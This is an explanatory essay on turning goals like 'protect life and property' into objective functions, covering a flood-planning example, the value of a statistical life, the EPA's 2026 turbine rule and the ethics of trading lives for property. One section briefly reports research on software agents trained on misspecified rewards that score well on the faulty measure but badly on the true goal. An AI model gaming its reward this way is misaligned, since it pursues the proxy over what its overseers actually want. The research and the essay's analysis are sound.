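# Choosing an objective function for a social system: lives, property, proxy metrics and how to test the target

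## Turning "protect life and property" into an objective function

An objective function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, so that a decision-maker can pick the option that scores highest. Engineers write objective functions for bridges and delivery routes, and economists write them for whole societies, but public agencies more often start from a statement of purpose. The US National Weather Service issues forecasts and warnings "for the protection of life and property and enhancement of the national economy". This statement names the target an objective function should capture, which is fewer deaths, less damage and a stronger economy, but it doesn't give a way to score outcomes. Two officials can therefore both accept the statement and read it correctly, yet rank the same two flood projects in opposite orders.

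Several fields have long worked on parts of the problem of turning "protect life and property" into a score. Moral philosophers ask which goods people may trade for others. Welfare economists ask how to add up the well-being of many people, and risk regulators have to put numbers on small chances of death. Statisticians work on estimating the effects of a levee or a housing policy, which may take decades to appear.

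### The parts of an optimisation problem

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) defines optimisation as choosing, from a set M of possible objects, an x such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M, where f is a function that scores the objects. This definition requires f to make every pair of objects comparable, so no two can be left unranked. Much of the dispute over lives and property concerns this requirement.

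*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) sets out the other parts of a working problem. The decision variable is whatever the decision-maker controls. Constraints are conditions that an option must meet before its score counts. A constraint rules options out but does not affect how the remaining options rank, so a developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will tend to build exactly the minimum.

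The choice of which value to maximise and which to treat as a constraint matters a good deal. Laufer and colleagues describe a city that can provide transport in two ways. It can contract with private firms, which maximise profit subject to an agreed level of service in low-income neighbourhoods, or it can give a public agency a budget and tell it to maximise access. Both arrangements involve access and money, but people in the poorer neighbourhoods may end up with very different bus services.

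An exchange rate is how much of one good, such as property, can be traded for one unit of another, such as a death prevented, under a given rule. Regulators usually base theirs on the value of a statistical life, which is the total many people would pay for small reductions in risk that together would be expected to prevent one death. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of the target, as insurance claims might be used in place of flood damage.

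### A river town with $60 million

In this hypothetical example, with invented figures, a town on a river that floods has $60 million, enough for one of three projects. The benefits below are expected totals compared with doing nothing.

| Option | Project | Cost | Damage prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Levee round the business district | $60 million | $150 million | 2 |
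| B | Warning and evacuation system | $60 million | $10 million | 9 |
| C | Buy-out of poor households on the floodplain | $60 million | $60 million | 6 |

A council that counts only lives picks B, and one that counts only property picks A. A council that counts both has to decide how much property it would give up to prevent one more death. If that amount is v million dollars, the scores are 150 + 2v for A, 10 + 9v for B and 60 + 6v for C. A and B tie at 190 points each when v is 20. The levee (A) scores highest if the council values preventing a death at less than $20 million, and the warning system (B) scores highest if it values it at more.

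C never has the highest score, even though it prevents more deaths than A and more damage than B. At the tie it scores 180, and at any other rate it trails either A or B by more. Moving from A to C gives up $90 million of property protection to prevent four more deaths, or $22.5 million each. Moving from C to B gives up another $50 million to prevent three more, or about $16.7 million each. A town willing to pay the higher price for the first four would also pay the lower price for the next three, so it would choose B over C.

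A different form of rule does pick C, with the same goods and figures. Suppose the council requires any project to prevent at least five deaths, then chooses the one that prevents the most damage. The levee fails the requirement, and the buy-out beats the warning system because it prevents $60 million in damage rather than $10 million.

### What the phrase leaves open

The phrase "protect life and property" does not specify whose lives and property count. In the Flood Control Act of 1936, the U.S. Congress declared that the federal government should take part in flood works where "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue" exceed the estimated costs, and where the lives and social security of people are otherwise adversely affected. A dollar saved for a shop owner therefore counts the same as a dollar saved for a tenant. If the town counts only property, the levee easily passes the cost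 test, the warning system fails, and the buy-out also fails because its benefits only equal its costs. If the town also counts prevented deaths as a benefit, the buy-out passes at any positive value per death prevented, while the warning system needs a value of about $5.6 million. Several projects may pass Congress's test, so a town with money for only one still needs its own way to choose among them.

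"Protect life and property" also doesn't specify a time period. None of the river town's figures is dated, and a project that looks best over thirty years may not look best over a hundred. The phrase doesn't define damage either. Damage could include repair bills, lost trade or the fall in a house's sale price, and these measures will not always favour the same project.

Officials seem to set their own exchange rate between lives and property. In *How Public Managers Make Tradeoffs Regarding Lives*, Roberts, Velotti and Wernstedt (2021) asked local government managers in the United States to choose between hypothetical flood plans. The managers traded lives against project cost and property damage, and public works managers were more averse to deaths than city managers and planners were. For *Values From the Frontlines*, Wernstedt, Velotti and Roberts (2025) surveyed more than 600 county-level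 planners and emergency managers in 47 states. Both professions preferred cheaper plans with fewer deaths and less damage, but emergency managers put more weight on reducing deaths and overall damage, while planners put more weight on limiting damage in lower-income areas. In the river town, the choice between the warning system and the buy-out could depend on which department drafts the plan.

These were answers to invented scenarios, and real decisions under local pressure may differ. Perhaps more importantly, the American Planning Association's *Lives Are Not the Only Thing That Matters in Hazard Planning* says that official plans rarely discuss the trade-off openly, which would leave residents with no stated rate to object to.

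Asking the public does not easily fill the gap. The 2035 Initiative's *Public Favors Building Barriers Over Moving Away* reports that in surveys in the United States and Germany, the number of lives at risk swayed respondents far more than property losses did. But respondents also strongly preferred protective barriers to paying people to relocate, even where floods were frequent. Someone with both preferences might dislike the levee because it prevents so few deaths and the buy-out because it moves people from their homes. That person values staying put for its own sake, which "life and property" leaves out.

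### Three ways to get the target wrong

An objective function can include the wrong goods, give the right goods the wrong weights, or use a metric that measures something other than those goods. Distinguishing these faults helps because each needs a different fix.

Research on software agents shows some of the ways an objective function can go wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes nine faulty scoring rules across four simulated environments. In each case the researchers trained an agent on the faulty score and then judged its behaviour by the true one. Some rules included the right factors, such as commuting time and the hard acceleration that raises emissions, but gave them the wrong relative importance. Others used a different quantity to capture the same concept. Others measured the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds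 only on its highways, because monitoring every road costs too much, may push congestion onto local streets.

That scheme assumes someone has the true score to compare against, and a town council does not. The council may have left something out of its list altogether. Laufer and colleagues describe a shirt company that picks its textile supplier by cost alone and ends up with a factory with dangerous conditions. They add that nobody can tell from the model whether the omission was careless or deliberate. Slogans also leave out things people value, often ones that everybody takes for granted. Car makers, for example, say they want to build the safest car without mentioning that it also has to take people places, though a car that stayed parked would best meet a goal of safety alone.

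If an objective function leaves out something valuable, more data will rarely fix the omission, because nobody collects figures on something they have not thought to value. The remedy is to revisit the list of goods with the people the decision affects. In the river town, that might mean asking floodplain households what they would lose in a buy-out besides the house.

If the weights are wrong, the council already has the relevant figures and can vary the exchange rate to see where the ranking flips. For the levee and the warning system, it flips at $20 million. If nobody, on reflection, would set the rate near that figure, the council can stop arguing about the exact rate.

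A bad measure needs to be checked against what it is meant to measure, and rechecked regularly, because a measure tends to lose its link with the target once people optimise it (Goodhart's law). Changing the weights when the measure is at fault can do harm. Suppose the town estimates flood damage from insurance claims, and many floodplain households have no insurance. Giving property more weight would then make matters worse for them, because the extra weight would go to insured households' losses.

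### Why a town is harder to optimise than a bridge

Jay Forrester, an engineer and professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described the difficulty to a committee of the US House of Representatives in October 1970. The published version, Forrester (1971), *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, begins by arguing that nobody would send a spaceship to the moon without prototypes and simulated trajectories. Social systems are far more complex, yet legislators redesign them by relying on the models in their heads. Those models are vague and change during a conversation, and the participants have different goals that they leave unstated.

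In Forrester's experience, people described the parts of a system fairly well but misjudged how the parts would behave together. The difficulty was feedback, in which an action changes conditions and those conditions in turn affect the result. His remedy was system dynamics, a method of writing each assumption into a computer model and running the model to see the consequences.

His best-known case came from work with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston. They modelled a declining city and tested four programmes on it: jobs for the unemployed, training, federal subsidy and low-cost housing. In the model, all four ranged from useless to harmful, whether judged by the city's economy or by the long-run effect on its low-income residents. The housing programme failed because it created a feedback loop. Cheap homes drew in people who needed work and took up land that employers might have used.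 Incomes fell until the city was no longer worth moving to. As the area became poorer, demand for more cheap housing grew.

The evidence for this is a simulation, and Forrester himself said that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it. The housing result depends heavily on the assumption that poor households move readily towards vacant homes, and it would be weaker if they moved less readily. His world model also gives reason for caution. In its basic run, falling quality of life had stopped population growth by 2020, when the world's population was still growing. The general claim that a well-meant policy can defeat itself through feedback is more secure than his conclusions about particular policies, each of which needs its own evidence.

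In a 1995 revision of the paper, Forrester described features of social systems that mislead people. Causes are often far from symptoms in both time and place, while something nearby appears to be the cause. A few points in the system have leverage, but people who find one tend to push it in the wrong direction. Policies that help in the short run often do harm in the long run.

An objective function runs into this kind of trouble because people, unlike the beams in an engineer's formula, change their behavior in response to the rule. Carissimo and Korecki give the example of the SAT, the American college entrance test, which is meant to find the best students. Once students know about the test, they study for its format or cheat, and families with money buy tutoring, so the score begins to reflect wealth as well as ability. In the river town, a levee might attract new shops and offices to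 the land behind it, and the $150 million estimate would then no longer match the property there.

Social systems also lack an agreed boundary. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a transit authority that sets road tolls and reserves lanes for shared cars. Tolls change how many people drive, which changes how useful the lanes are, and the lanes change how much the tolls bring in. An authority that settles one before the other will miss this interaction. Flood protection raises the same problem between places. The paper on the planners' survey notes that protecting people in one area may endanger people in another. A town that draws the boundary at its own limits will leave neighbouring towns out of its score.

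Finally, a council cannot test each option on the same town. If it builds the levee, it never sees how the same decades would have gone with the buy-out, whereas an engineer can load a test beam until it breaks and make another. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber counted this difficulty among the marks of what they called wicked problems. Simulation is a partial substitute, but its results depend on the same assumptions that are in doubt.

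### The dispute over single scores

Some writers conclude that public bodies should not use a single score. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that people's values differ too much for one number to represent them all. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. There are usually many such outcomes, and choosing among them is the question of fairness. The river town has a similar problem. None of its three options beats another on both lives and property, so a method that only discards inferior options would keep all three. Carissimo and Korecki hold that the remaining choice is moral and cannot be made by computation.

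Richard de Neufville gives a milder version of this view in an MIT lecture on system design. He calls projects "preferred" rather than "best", and would use optimisation mainly to eliminate options that others beat on every count. He regards the weights that put deaths and dollars on one scale as assumptions that probably hold only over a limited range. For example, a hungry person cares first about food, but once fed cares more about better shelter than about more food.

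This objection is strong against a fixed exchange rate but weaker against scoring in general, because a score can use a rate that varies. If the river town multiplied damage prevented by deaths prevented, the levee would score 300, the warning system 90 and the buy-out 360. The buy-out would rank first, which it could not do under any fixed rate. The council would still have to defend multiplication as the right rule.

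Kloumann and Tygert also cite a theorem about estimating three or more unrelated quantities, each measured with independent random error. The natural estimate of each quantity is the average of its own measurements. But James and Stein showed in 1961 that a method that lets each estimate depend on the others has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. A statistician judged only on that total should therefore let the height of a river influence an estimate of the price of wheat. Kloumann and Tygert take this as a sign that optimizing a single score leads to senseless combinations. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, that a better total need not mean a better result for each part. People who add up lives across neighbourhoods already face that objection on moral grounds.

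Their alternative is to work more as the law does, by setting boundaries and reacting quickly when something goes wrong. They argue that boundaries can hold up better than targets where people disagree or cheat, unless too many people push against them. But boundaries contain numbers too, and whoever sets the minimum number of deaths to prevent is trading lives against property. If the river town requires a project to prevent at least two deaths and then maximises property protection, it builds the levee. With a minimum of five, it chooses the buy-out, and with a minimum of eight, it chooses the warning system.

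Defenders of scoring argue that every choice implies a ranking, whether or not anyone writes it down. A Macmillan textbook uses the speed limit as an example. It puts deaths on American roads at roughly 44,000 a year. A national limit of 10 miles an hour would prevent many of them, so a country that allows 70 has accepted some of those deaths in return for quicker journeys. *The contested value of life*, a paper on health-care ethics, claims more generally that decisions set a value on life implicitly much more often than explicitly.

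The reply is right about rankings, but a single choice does not always imply a fixed rate. If the council builds the levee and uses a fixed rate, it values preventing a death at no more than $20 million. If it chooses the buy-out (C), no fixed rate can explain the choice, because preferring C to A requires a rate above $22.5 million and preferring C to B requires one below about $16.7 million. The choice alone does not show whether the council is applying a minimum, letting the rate vary, or counting something outside the table, such as the poverty of the households.

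An implied ranking doesn't justify a decision either. Kloumann and Tygert point out that anyone can write a function that gives 1 to whatever actually happened and 0 to everything else, and any decision can be said to maximise such a function. Laufer and colleagues make the same criticism of decisions that officials call "optimal" after making them. A score can guide a choice, and critics can hold someone to it, only if it was written down beforehand.

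The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went the other way in January 2026, when it announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of rules for fine particles and ozone. According to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*, the agency wanted to wait until it had enough confidence in the modelling, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved. Newsday reported that the agency would keep counting the costs to industry. Doubt about a figure is a fair reason to publish a range. Each limit the agency sets still accepts some deaths to avoid some expense, and leaving out the value of the benefits while keeping the costs makes it harder for outsiders to see the rate at which the agency trades one for the other.

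## Putting a money value on small risks of death

The health values that the EPA stopped publishing rest on an idea from 1968. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the American economist Thomas Schelling asked what people would pay for a slightly smaller chance of dying, rather than what a person's life is worth. Lives have no market price, but people trade money against small risks all the time, for instance by paying extra for a car with better brakes.

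Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces the problem to a plan for nuclear war. In 1949 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to find the best mix of bombs and bombers for a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations to find the one that would do the most damage within a fixed budget of money and nuclear material. They gave aircrews' lives no weight because they saw no way to quantify their value. The winning plan used large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, including many decoys. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. Other assumptions also favored this plan, such as allowing only one strike, which meant that crews had no further value in the model once they returned.

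RAND's economists then took up what the institute called the "criterion problem", how to score things that analysts could not measure well. Nearly twenty years later, Schelling's answer was to look at risks. Banzhaf gives the example of a city of one million people where cleaner air lowers everyone's chance of early death by 1 in 500,000. The city can expect two fewer deaths, and each resident's own odds improve very slightly. Residents can say what that improvement is worth to them, and the value of a statistical life connects that amount to the value the city needs for the two deaths.

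The name has caused trouble ever since. The economist Trudy Cameron wants to retire it because the public reasonably takes "value" to mean intrinsic worth and "life" to mean a person's life. She would refer instead to people's willingness to swap money for "microrisks". Banzhaf thinks that blurring lives and risks helped the government adopt the idea, since officials wanted a figure per life and economists could only measure a price for risk.

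### From a small payment to a value per death

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay up to $1,420 to remove it. Together they would pay up to $14.2 million. Removing the hazard prevents one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $14.2 million. This figure is the sum of what they would each pay to remove a small risk, not a price any of them has put on a life.

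The size of the group doesn't affect the amount paid per expected death prevented. If N people each pay dw to cut their risk of death by dp, they pay N × dw in total to prevent N × dp expected deaths. N cancels, leaving dw/dp, the rate at which one person exchanges money for safety. At the rate above, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death (a "micromort") is worth $14.20.

Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, set out the standard model of where that rate comes from. A person has wealth w and survives the year with probability p. Their utility, the economist's measure of how well off someone is, is u(w) if they live and a lower v(w) if they die. The utility at death need not be zero, because people care about what they leave to their heirs. The person's expected utility is p·u(w) + (1 − p)·v(w).

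A small increase in the chance of survival raises expected utility at the rate u(w) − v(w). Paying a dollar lowers it by p·u′(w) + (1 − p)·v′(w), where u′ and v′ are the utility of one extra dollar in life and in death. The most that the person will pay is the sum at which the gain and the loss are equal, and this gives the formula:

Value of a statistical life = [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [p·u′(w) + (1 − p)·v′(w)]

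The numerator is the gain in utility from surviving. The denominator is the expected marginal utility of money, which is the utility of one more dollar averaged over the chances that the person lives or dies. Dividing utility by utility per dollar gives an amount in dollars.

Under the formula, the value rises with wealth, because richer people have more to lose by dying and miss each dollar less. Whether public agencies should let it vary with income or age is a separate moral dispute. The value also rises with the risk of death a person already faces, because someone who will probably die anyway has little other use for money and so will spend it freely on a better chance of survival. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect.

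### Why the figure stops at small risks

The rate holds only for small changes in risk. Suppose a person has $14.2 million, would otherwise be certain to survive the year, values every dollar equally and gets nothing from leaving money behind. Then u(w) is w, v(w) is zero and p is 1, so the formula gives exactly $14.2 million.

This person would want about $1,420 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which matches the rate. They would want $14.2 million to accept an even chance of death, twice the $7.1 million calculated from the rate, and $127.8 million to accept a nine in ten chance, ten times the calculated amount. No sum would be enough for certain death, because in this example money has no value to the person after they die.

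People's wealth limits what they can pay to escape a risk. Someone with $50,000 can pay $1,420 to remove a small risk of death, and may think it a good bargain, but cannot pay $14.2 million to escape certain death. This doesn't mean that their life is worth $50,000 or that paying the $1,420 was a mistake.

Hammitt and Treich add that an average value works for a whole population only if everyone's change in risk is small. In the river town, the method applies if the nine deaths that the warning system prevents come from small risks to several thousand residents. If most of the danger falls on a few dozen people in one low-lying street, the system cuts each person's risk by a large amount, and multiplying nine by a standard figure no longer measures what that cut is worth to them. Those people are also close to being named victims, whom many philosophers would treat differently from statistical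 ones.

### Estimates from wages and from surveys

One way to estimate the value of a statistical life is to compare pay in jobs of differing danger. Economists gather data on many workers and control for schooling, experience, industry and other factors that affect pay. If a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death then pays $1,420 more a year, the implied value is $14.2 million. The method is attractive because it uses wages that employers actually pay to workers who face the risk.

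Wage-based estimates can be too high or too low. Dangerous work is often also dirty, noisy or remote, so part of the extra pay may compensate for those conditions, making the estimate too high. Workers with skills not recorded in the data can get both higher pay and safer jobs, which hides some of the premium for danger and makes the estimate too low. Records often give the average risk for an industry or occupation instead of the risk in a particular job, and random errors of this sort usually bias the estimate towards zero. People who mind risk least are also the most likely to take risky jobs, so the premium they accept may be smaller than the rest of the population would want. The method also relies on workers knowing the dangers and being able to find safer work, which is doubtful in some labour markets.

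A study that finds no extra pay for danger looks like a failed study, so journals are less likely to print it. This probably makes the average of the published estimates too high.

The other way is to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. Surveys can cover groups that wage data miss, such as retired people, and risks that few people face at work, such as a flood at night. But respondents don't have to pay the sum they name, so they may overstate it. They may also refuse to name one because the question offends them.

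A less obvious weakness is that people handle small probabilities badly. Hammitt and Treich note that the amount people say they would pay barely changes with the size of the risk. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on which risk the survey designer chooses. If a respondent offers $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, the implied value is $5 million per death, but if they offer the same amount to remove a risk of 5 in 10,000, it is $1 million.

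The results differ a good deal. W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy's review of wage studies, *The Value of a Statistical Life* (2003), put the median estimate for the United States at about $7 million in 2000 prices. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reviewed surveys instead in *Mortality Risk Valuation in Environment, Health and Transport Policies* (2012). It recommended a base value of $3 million for its members, in 2005 prices, with a range of $1.5 million to $4.5 million. OECD members are on average poorer than the United States, which explains some of the gap, but the difference in method probably explains some too.

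### Official figures and the river town

Governments have to pick a number despite this spread. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses one for road and other transport projects. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, lists $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025. The method has not changed since 2013, and the increase reflects higher prices and higher real incomes.

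Britain's Department for Transport uses a much lower figure for preventing a road death, somewhat over £2 million (roughly $3 million). It bases the figure largely on surveys from the 1990s and updates it as national income grows. The figure includes lost output and medical costs as well as what people would pay to be safer.

The river town's council can now replace the unknown v in its scores with a number. The table shows each score in millions of dollars, calculated as the damage prevented plus the number of deaths prevented times the value of preventing one death.

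| Value per death prevented | A (levee) | B (warning system) | C (buy-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million (roughly the British figure) | 156 | 37 | 78 |
| $9.1 million (DOT, 2012) | 168.2 | 91.9 | 114.6 |
| $14.2 million (DOT, 2025) | 178.4 | 137.8 | 145.2 |
| $20 million | 190 | 190 | 180 |
| $25 million | 200 | 235 | 210 |

At the official value of $14.2 million per death prevented, the levee ranks first and the warning system last, although the warning system prevents more than four times as many deaths as the levee. The warning system trails the levee by $40.6 million and would overtake it only if the official value rose above $20 million.

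The levee is the better choice at both the British and American figures, so the difference between them does not matter for this town. Uncertainty within the American figure matters more. The 2013 guidance told analysts to repeat their calculations with a low value of $5.2 million and a high value of $12.9 million, in 2012 prices. If those limits had risen in step with the main figure, they would now be about $8 million and $20 million. The levee would be the better choice over nearly the whole range and tie at the top. A council that relied on the official range could choose the levee fairly safely if it trusted the estimates of damage and deaths.

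The town would also have to update all its figures together. The American figure grew by about 3.5 per cent a year between 2012 and 2025. At that rate it would reach $20 million around 2035, and if the council had left its property figures in 2025 prices, the warning system would then appear to match the alternative. But much of the increase would be inflation, which also raises the cost of repairing buildings. The town would have reason to change its decision only if the value of preventing a death rose relative to the value of property.

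### The EPA's decision on fine particles and ozone

The EPA announced its change of practice in a January 2026 rule on new gas turbines, most of which drive power plants or gas pipelines. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form ozone and fine particles in the air. A November 2024 proposal would have required many of the larger and busier turbines to meet limits based on catalytic equipment, which uses ammonia to break down nitrogen oxides. The final rule bases its limits on that equipment only for large turbines that run more than 45 per cent of the time. It also loosens the 2006 limit for large, fuel-efficient turbines that run less often.

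The two official analyses cover the years 2025 to 2032. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) put a dollar value on the proposal's health effects, but EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) does not do so for the final rule.

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on industry's costs | $166 million more | $33.8 million to $87.0 million less |
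| Health benefit of less nitrogen oxide | $195 million or $674 million | No figure |
| Harm from extra ammonia and carbon dioxide | $88.4 million or $169 million | No figure |
| Net benefit | −$58.7 million or $340 million | No figure |
| Nitrogen oxides cut in 2032 | 2,659 tons | 15 to 296 tons |

The analyses use slightly different prices and discount rates (2 per cent in 2024, and 3 per cent for the 2026 figures shown), so the columns are only roughly comparable. The paired figures in the 2024 column are separate estimates, not the ends of a range. Under the lower estimate, the stricter proposal's costs would have exceeded its benefits. News reports tended to omit that estimate. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported only that the proposal would have brought net benefits of up to $340 million.

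The 2026 saving is the $53.2 million to $106.4 million saved by efficient turbines, which burn less fuel, minus $19.4 million of extra costs for turbines facing tighter limits. The agency counted fuel savings over each efficient turbine's full thirty-year life, but counted the running costs of pollution controls only up to 2032. That makes the rule look cheaper than it would if both covered the same years.

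The agency said it dropped the health values because its past practice "often provided the public with a false sense of precision". To estimate health benefits quickly, it had multiplied tons of pollution by an average value per ton. That average doesn't account for where the pollution goes, how it reacts in the air or how many people breathe it. The agency also doubted the estimates of harm in places that already meet the national air standards. It said it would keep counting emissions in the meantime.

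The complaint about precision has some merit. No per-ton values existed for turbines, so the 2024 analysts used those for industrial boilers. When they instead used the values for power plants and for oil and gas pipelines, the benefits ranged from $151 million to $749 million. The agency also sometimes made bolder claims in its publicity than in its analysis. When it tightened the national standard for fine particles in 2024, it announced as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

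Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) answered the agency point by point in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, written for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. They write that the EPA had reported uncertainty for decades, that its software produced a range of possible values as well as a central estimate for each health effect, and that panels of outside scientists had repeatedly reviewed and supported the methods. On whether pollution below the national standards causes harm, they cite expert reviews that found no safe threshold for fine particles.

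Their strongest point is that the agency left out benefits because they were uncertain, but kept its cost estimates and gave their uncertainty only a few lines. Its published cost range reflects uncertainty about how many efficient turbines companies might build, but not about what each one costs. Cost estimates can also be badly wrong. According to a letter against the new policy signed by AAFA (2026), an American asthma and allergy charity, the EPA later judged that it had overestimated the yearly cost of its 2012 mercury rule by as much as $7 billion.

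Hubbell is not neutral, since he led the team that built the EPA's benefits software, but the point about treating costs and benefits alike does not depend on trusting that software. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, even though it argues that past practice exaggerated the benefits of cutting fine particles. It argues that leaving those benefits out altogether cannot be the remedy.

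Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reported that six environmental petitioners asked a federal appeals court in March to review the rule, and that the oil and gas industry brought its own challenge. In May, Zeldin told members of Congress that the agency was working on a new number, which he hoped its science advisory board would support, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026).

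Meanwhile the agency made decisions about air pollution with far larger sums at stake. In 2026 it repealed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February and for power plants in September. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, co-written by Hubbell and published that November, estimated the extra ozone and fine particles that would follow. For the power plant repeal alone, it valued the lost health benefits at more than double the EPA's estimate of the savings. With the vehicle repeal and a planned weakening of other vehicle limits, it expected 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. Those totals are much less certain than the turbine figures because they depend on forecasts of electricity demand and car sales decades ahead.

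### Whether an unpriced benefit counts as zero

Critics said that the EPA had in effect valued cleaner air at zero. Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for pricing health risks, told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Cuts People Out of the Picture* says more cautiously that an agency that does not quantify a benefit runs a high risk of treating it as zero. EPA spokeswoman Brigit Hirsch replied that not monetising an effect does not equal "not considering or not valuing" it.

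The critics describe the published accounts correctly. The agency added up costs and savings and reported a net saving. Its total would have been the same if it had entered zero dollars for the health effect.

A rough calculation shows that the gap could matter. The 2024 proposal would have cut about 8,800 tons of nitrogen oxides by 2032, so its benefit estimates come to about $22,000 or $77,000 a ton. Under the agency's lower assumption about how many efficient turbines companies will build, those turbines would emit an extra 987 tons by 2032. At the 2024 values, that pollution would do between $22 million and $76 million of harm, compared with fuel savings of $53.2 million over thirty years. The harm figures cover only the first six years of pollution.

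"Zero" is too strong a description of the decision, because the agency still tightened some limits, at a cost of $19.4 million for about 1,750 tons, or some $11,000 a ton. An agency that gave cleaner air no weight would have had no reason to impose that cost, unless the law forced it to. The agency rejected the stricter proposal, which would have cost about $19,000 a ton. If both choices reflected a single price per ton, that price was between those two figures, above zero but below even the lower of the 2024 estimates.

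That inference is loose, because the law does not require the EPA to maximise net benefits. It requires limits that reflect the best system of emission reduction that has proved workable, taking account of cost and side effects on health and energy. The agency had also raised its estimate of what catalytic equipment costs.

The lack of a price also affected how the agency compared one harm with another. Environmental Defense Fund (2026), in a petition with three other groups, points out that the EPA gave extra ammonia as one reason for rejecting catalytic equipment on small and medium turbines. By the petition's count, the final rule avoids 178 tons of ammonia in 2032 compared with the proposal, and gives up at least 2,363 tons of cuts in nitrogen oxides. Tons of different gases do not do equal harm, so the tonnages alone don't show which matters more. The 2024 analysis had put both in dollars,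 and under both of its estimates the benefit of cutting nitrogen oxides exceeded the harm from the extra ammonia. The petitioners are suing over the rule and have a strong incentive to stress this, but it follows from the agency's own earlier figures.

The agency can fairly cite precedent. Its spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the Biden administration had also left many air pollutants without a price, and that nobody had accused it of ignoring health. AAFA's letter confirms one case, a 2022 proposal on mercury from power plants that priced the benefits of cutting fine particles but not those of cutting mercury, and so understated the total benefits.

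Leaving a benefit out of a cost-benefit analysis does not change the result if the rule's other priced benefits already exceed its costs. The omission matters more for fine particles and ozone. Hubbell and Krupnick note that the deaths prevented by cutting these pollutants have accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for decades. If analyses left out those prevented deaths, many air rules would have few measured benefits to weigh against their costs.

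RAND's analysts learned the same thing from their bombing study. In 1950 Edward Barlow, who led the institute's next large project, warned that factors analysts could not yet quantify "tend to be omitted from serious consideration". Early in his career, Viscusi found the same problem in official studies of dams, which favoured building them partly because they ignored environmental damage that was hard to price.

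Decision-makers can also guard against this without setting a price. The first table of the river town's options lists deaths prevented without a dollar value, and a council could use its judgement to weigh them against the damage figures. Similarly, the EPA could have published the expected number of early deaths, with a wide range, and left out the dollars. Its 2026 analysis describes the illnesses that the pollution can cause and gives the amounts of pollution in tons, so readers have to work out for themselves how many people the looser limits might kill.

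## Whether lives may be traded for property at all

A council can list deaths and damage side by side without setting a price, but it still has to choose between them. If the river town builds the levee instead of the warning system, it saves an extra $140 million of property and accepts seven more deaths. Some philosophers hold that this exchange is wrong because life has lexical priority over property, which means that no amount of property can make up for any loss of life. The political philosopher John Rawls coined the term by analogy with a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. A council following this rule would compare deaths first and consider damage only when two options prevented the same number of deaths.

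### The case for putting life first

Owners can replace most property. A shopkeeper who loses her stock in a flood can buy more, and if an insurer or the town pays, she ends up about as well off as before. No payment can do that for someone who has drowned. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding serious physical harm comes before providing benefits, because such harm interferes with so many different aims. He bases this priority on autonomy, people's capacity to run their own lives, rather than on well-being. American safety and environmental law often requires more precaution than a comparison of costs and benefits would justify, and Keating defends this practice against the charge of irrationality.

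Another argument concerns whether many people's small losses can be added up to outweigh deaths. Suppose the $150 million that the levee saves consists of $5,000 for each of 30,000 owners. Choosing the levee over the warning system then spares each owner a $5,000 loss but leaves seven more people dead. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known theory behind this argument in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and he compares their objections one person at a time instead of adding them up.

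*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's main example. Jones lies injured in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match, suffering extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to run. Each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football, so Scanlon would rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubts that most people share this conviction.

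Frances Kamm, another American philosopher, reaches a similar view from a smaller case. A doctor can save either of two people, and saving one of them would also leave enough medicine to cure a stranger's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives.

Zhang (2024) notes in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation* that comparing people's claims one at a time handles a life against headaches well, but gives no ready reason to save many lives rather than one. A council needs such a reason to say that preventing nine deaths is better than preventing two. Scanlon suggested that an extra person's claim can break a tie, but critics were not persuaded. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's compromise is to add up claims only when each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.

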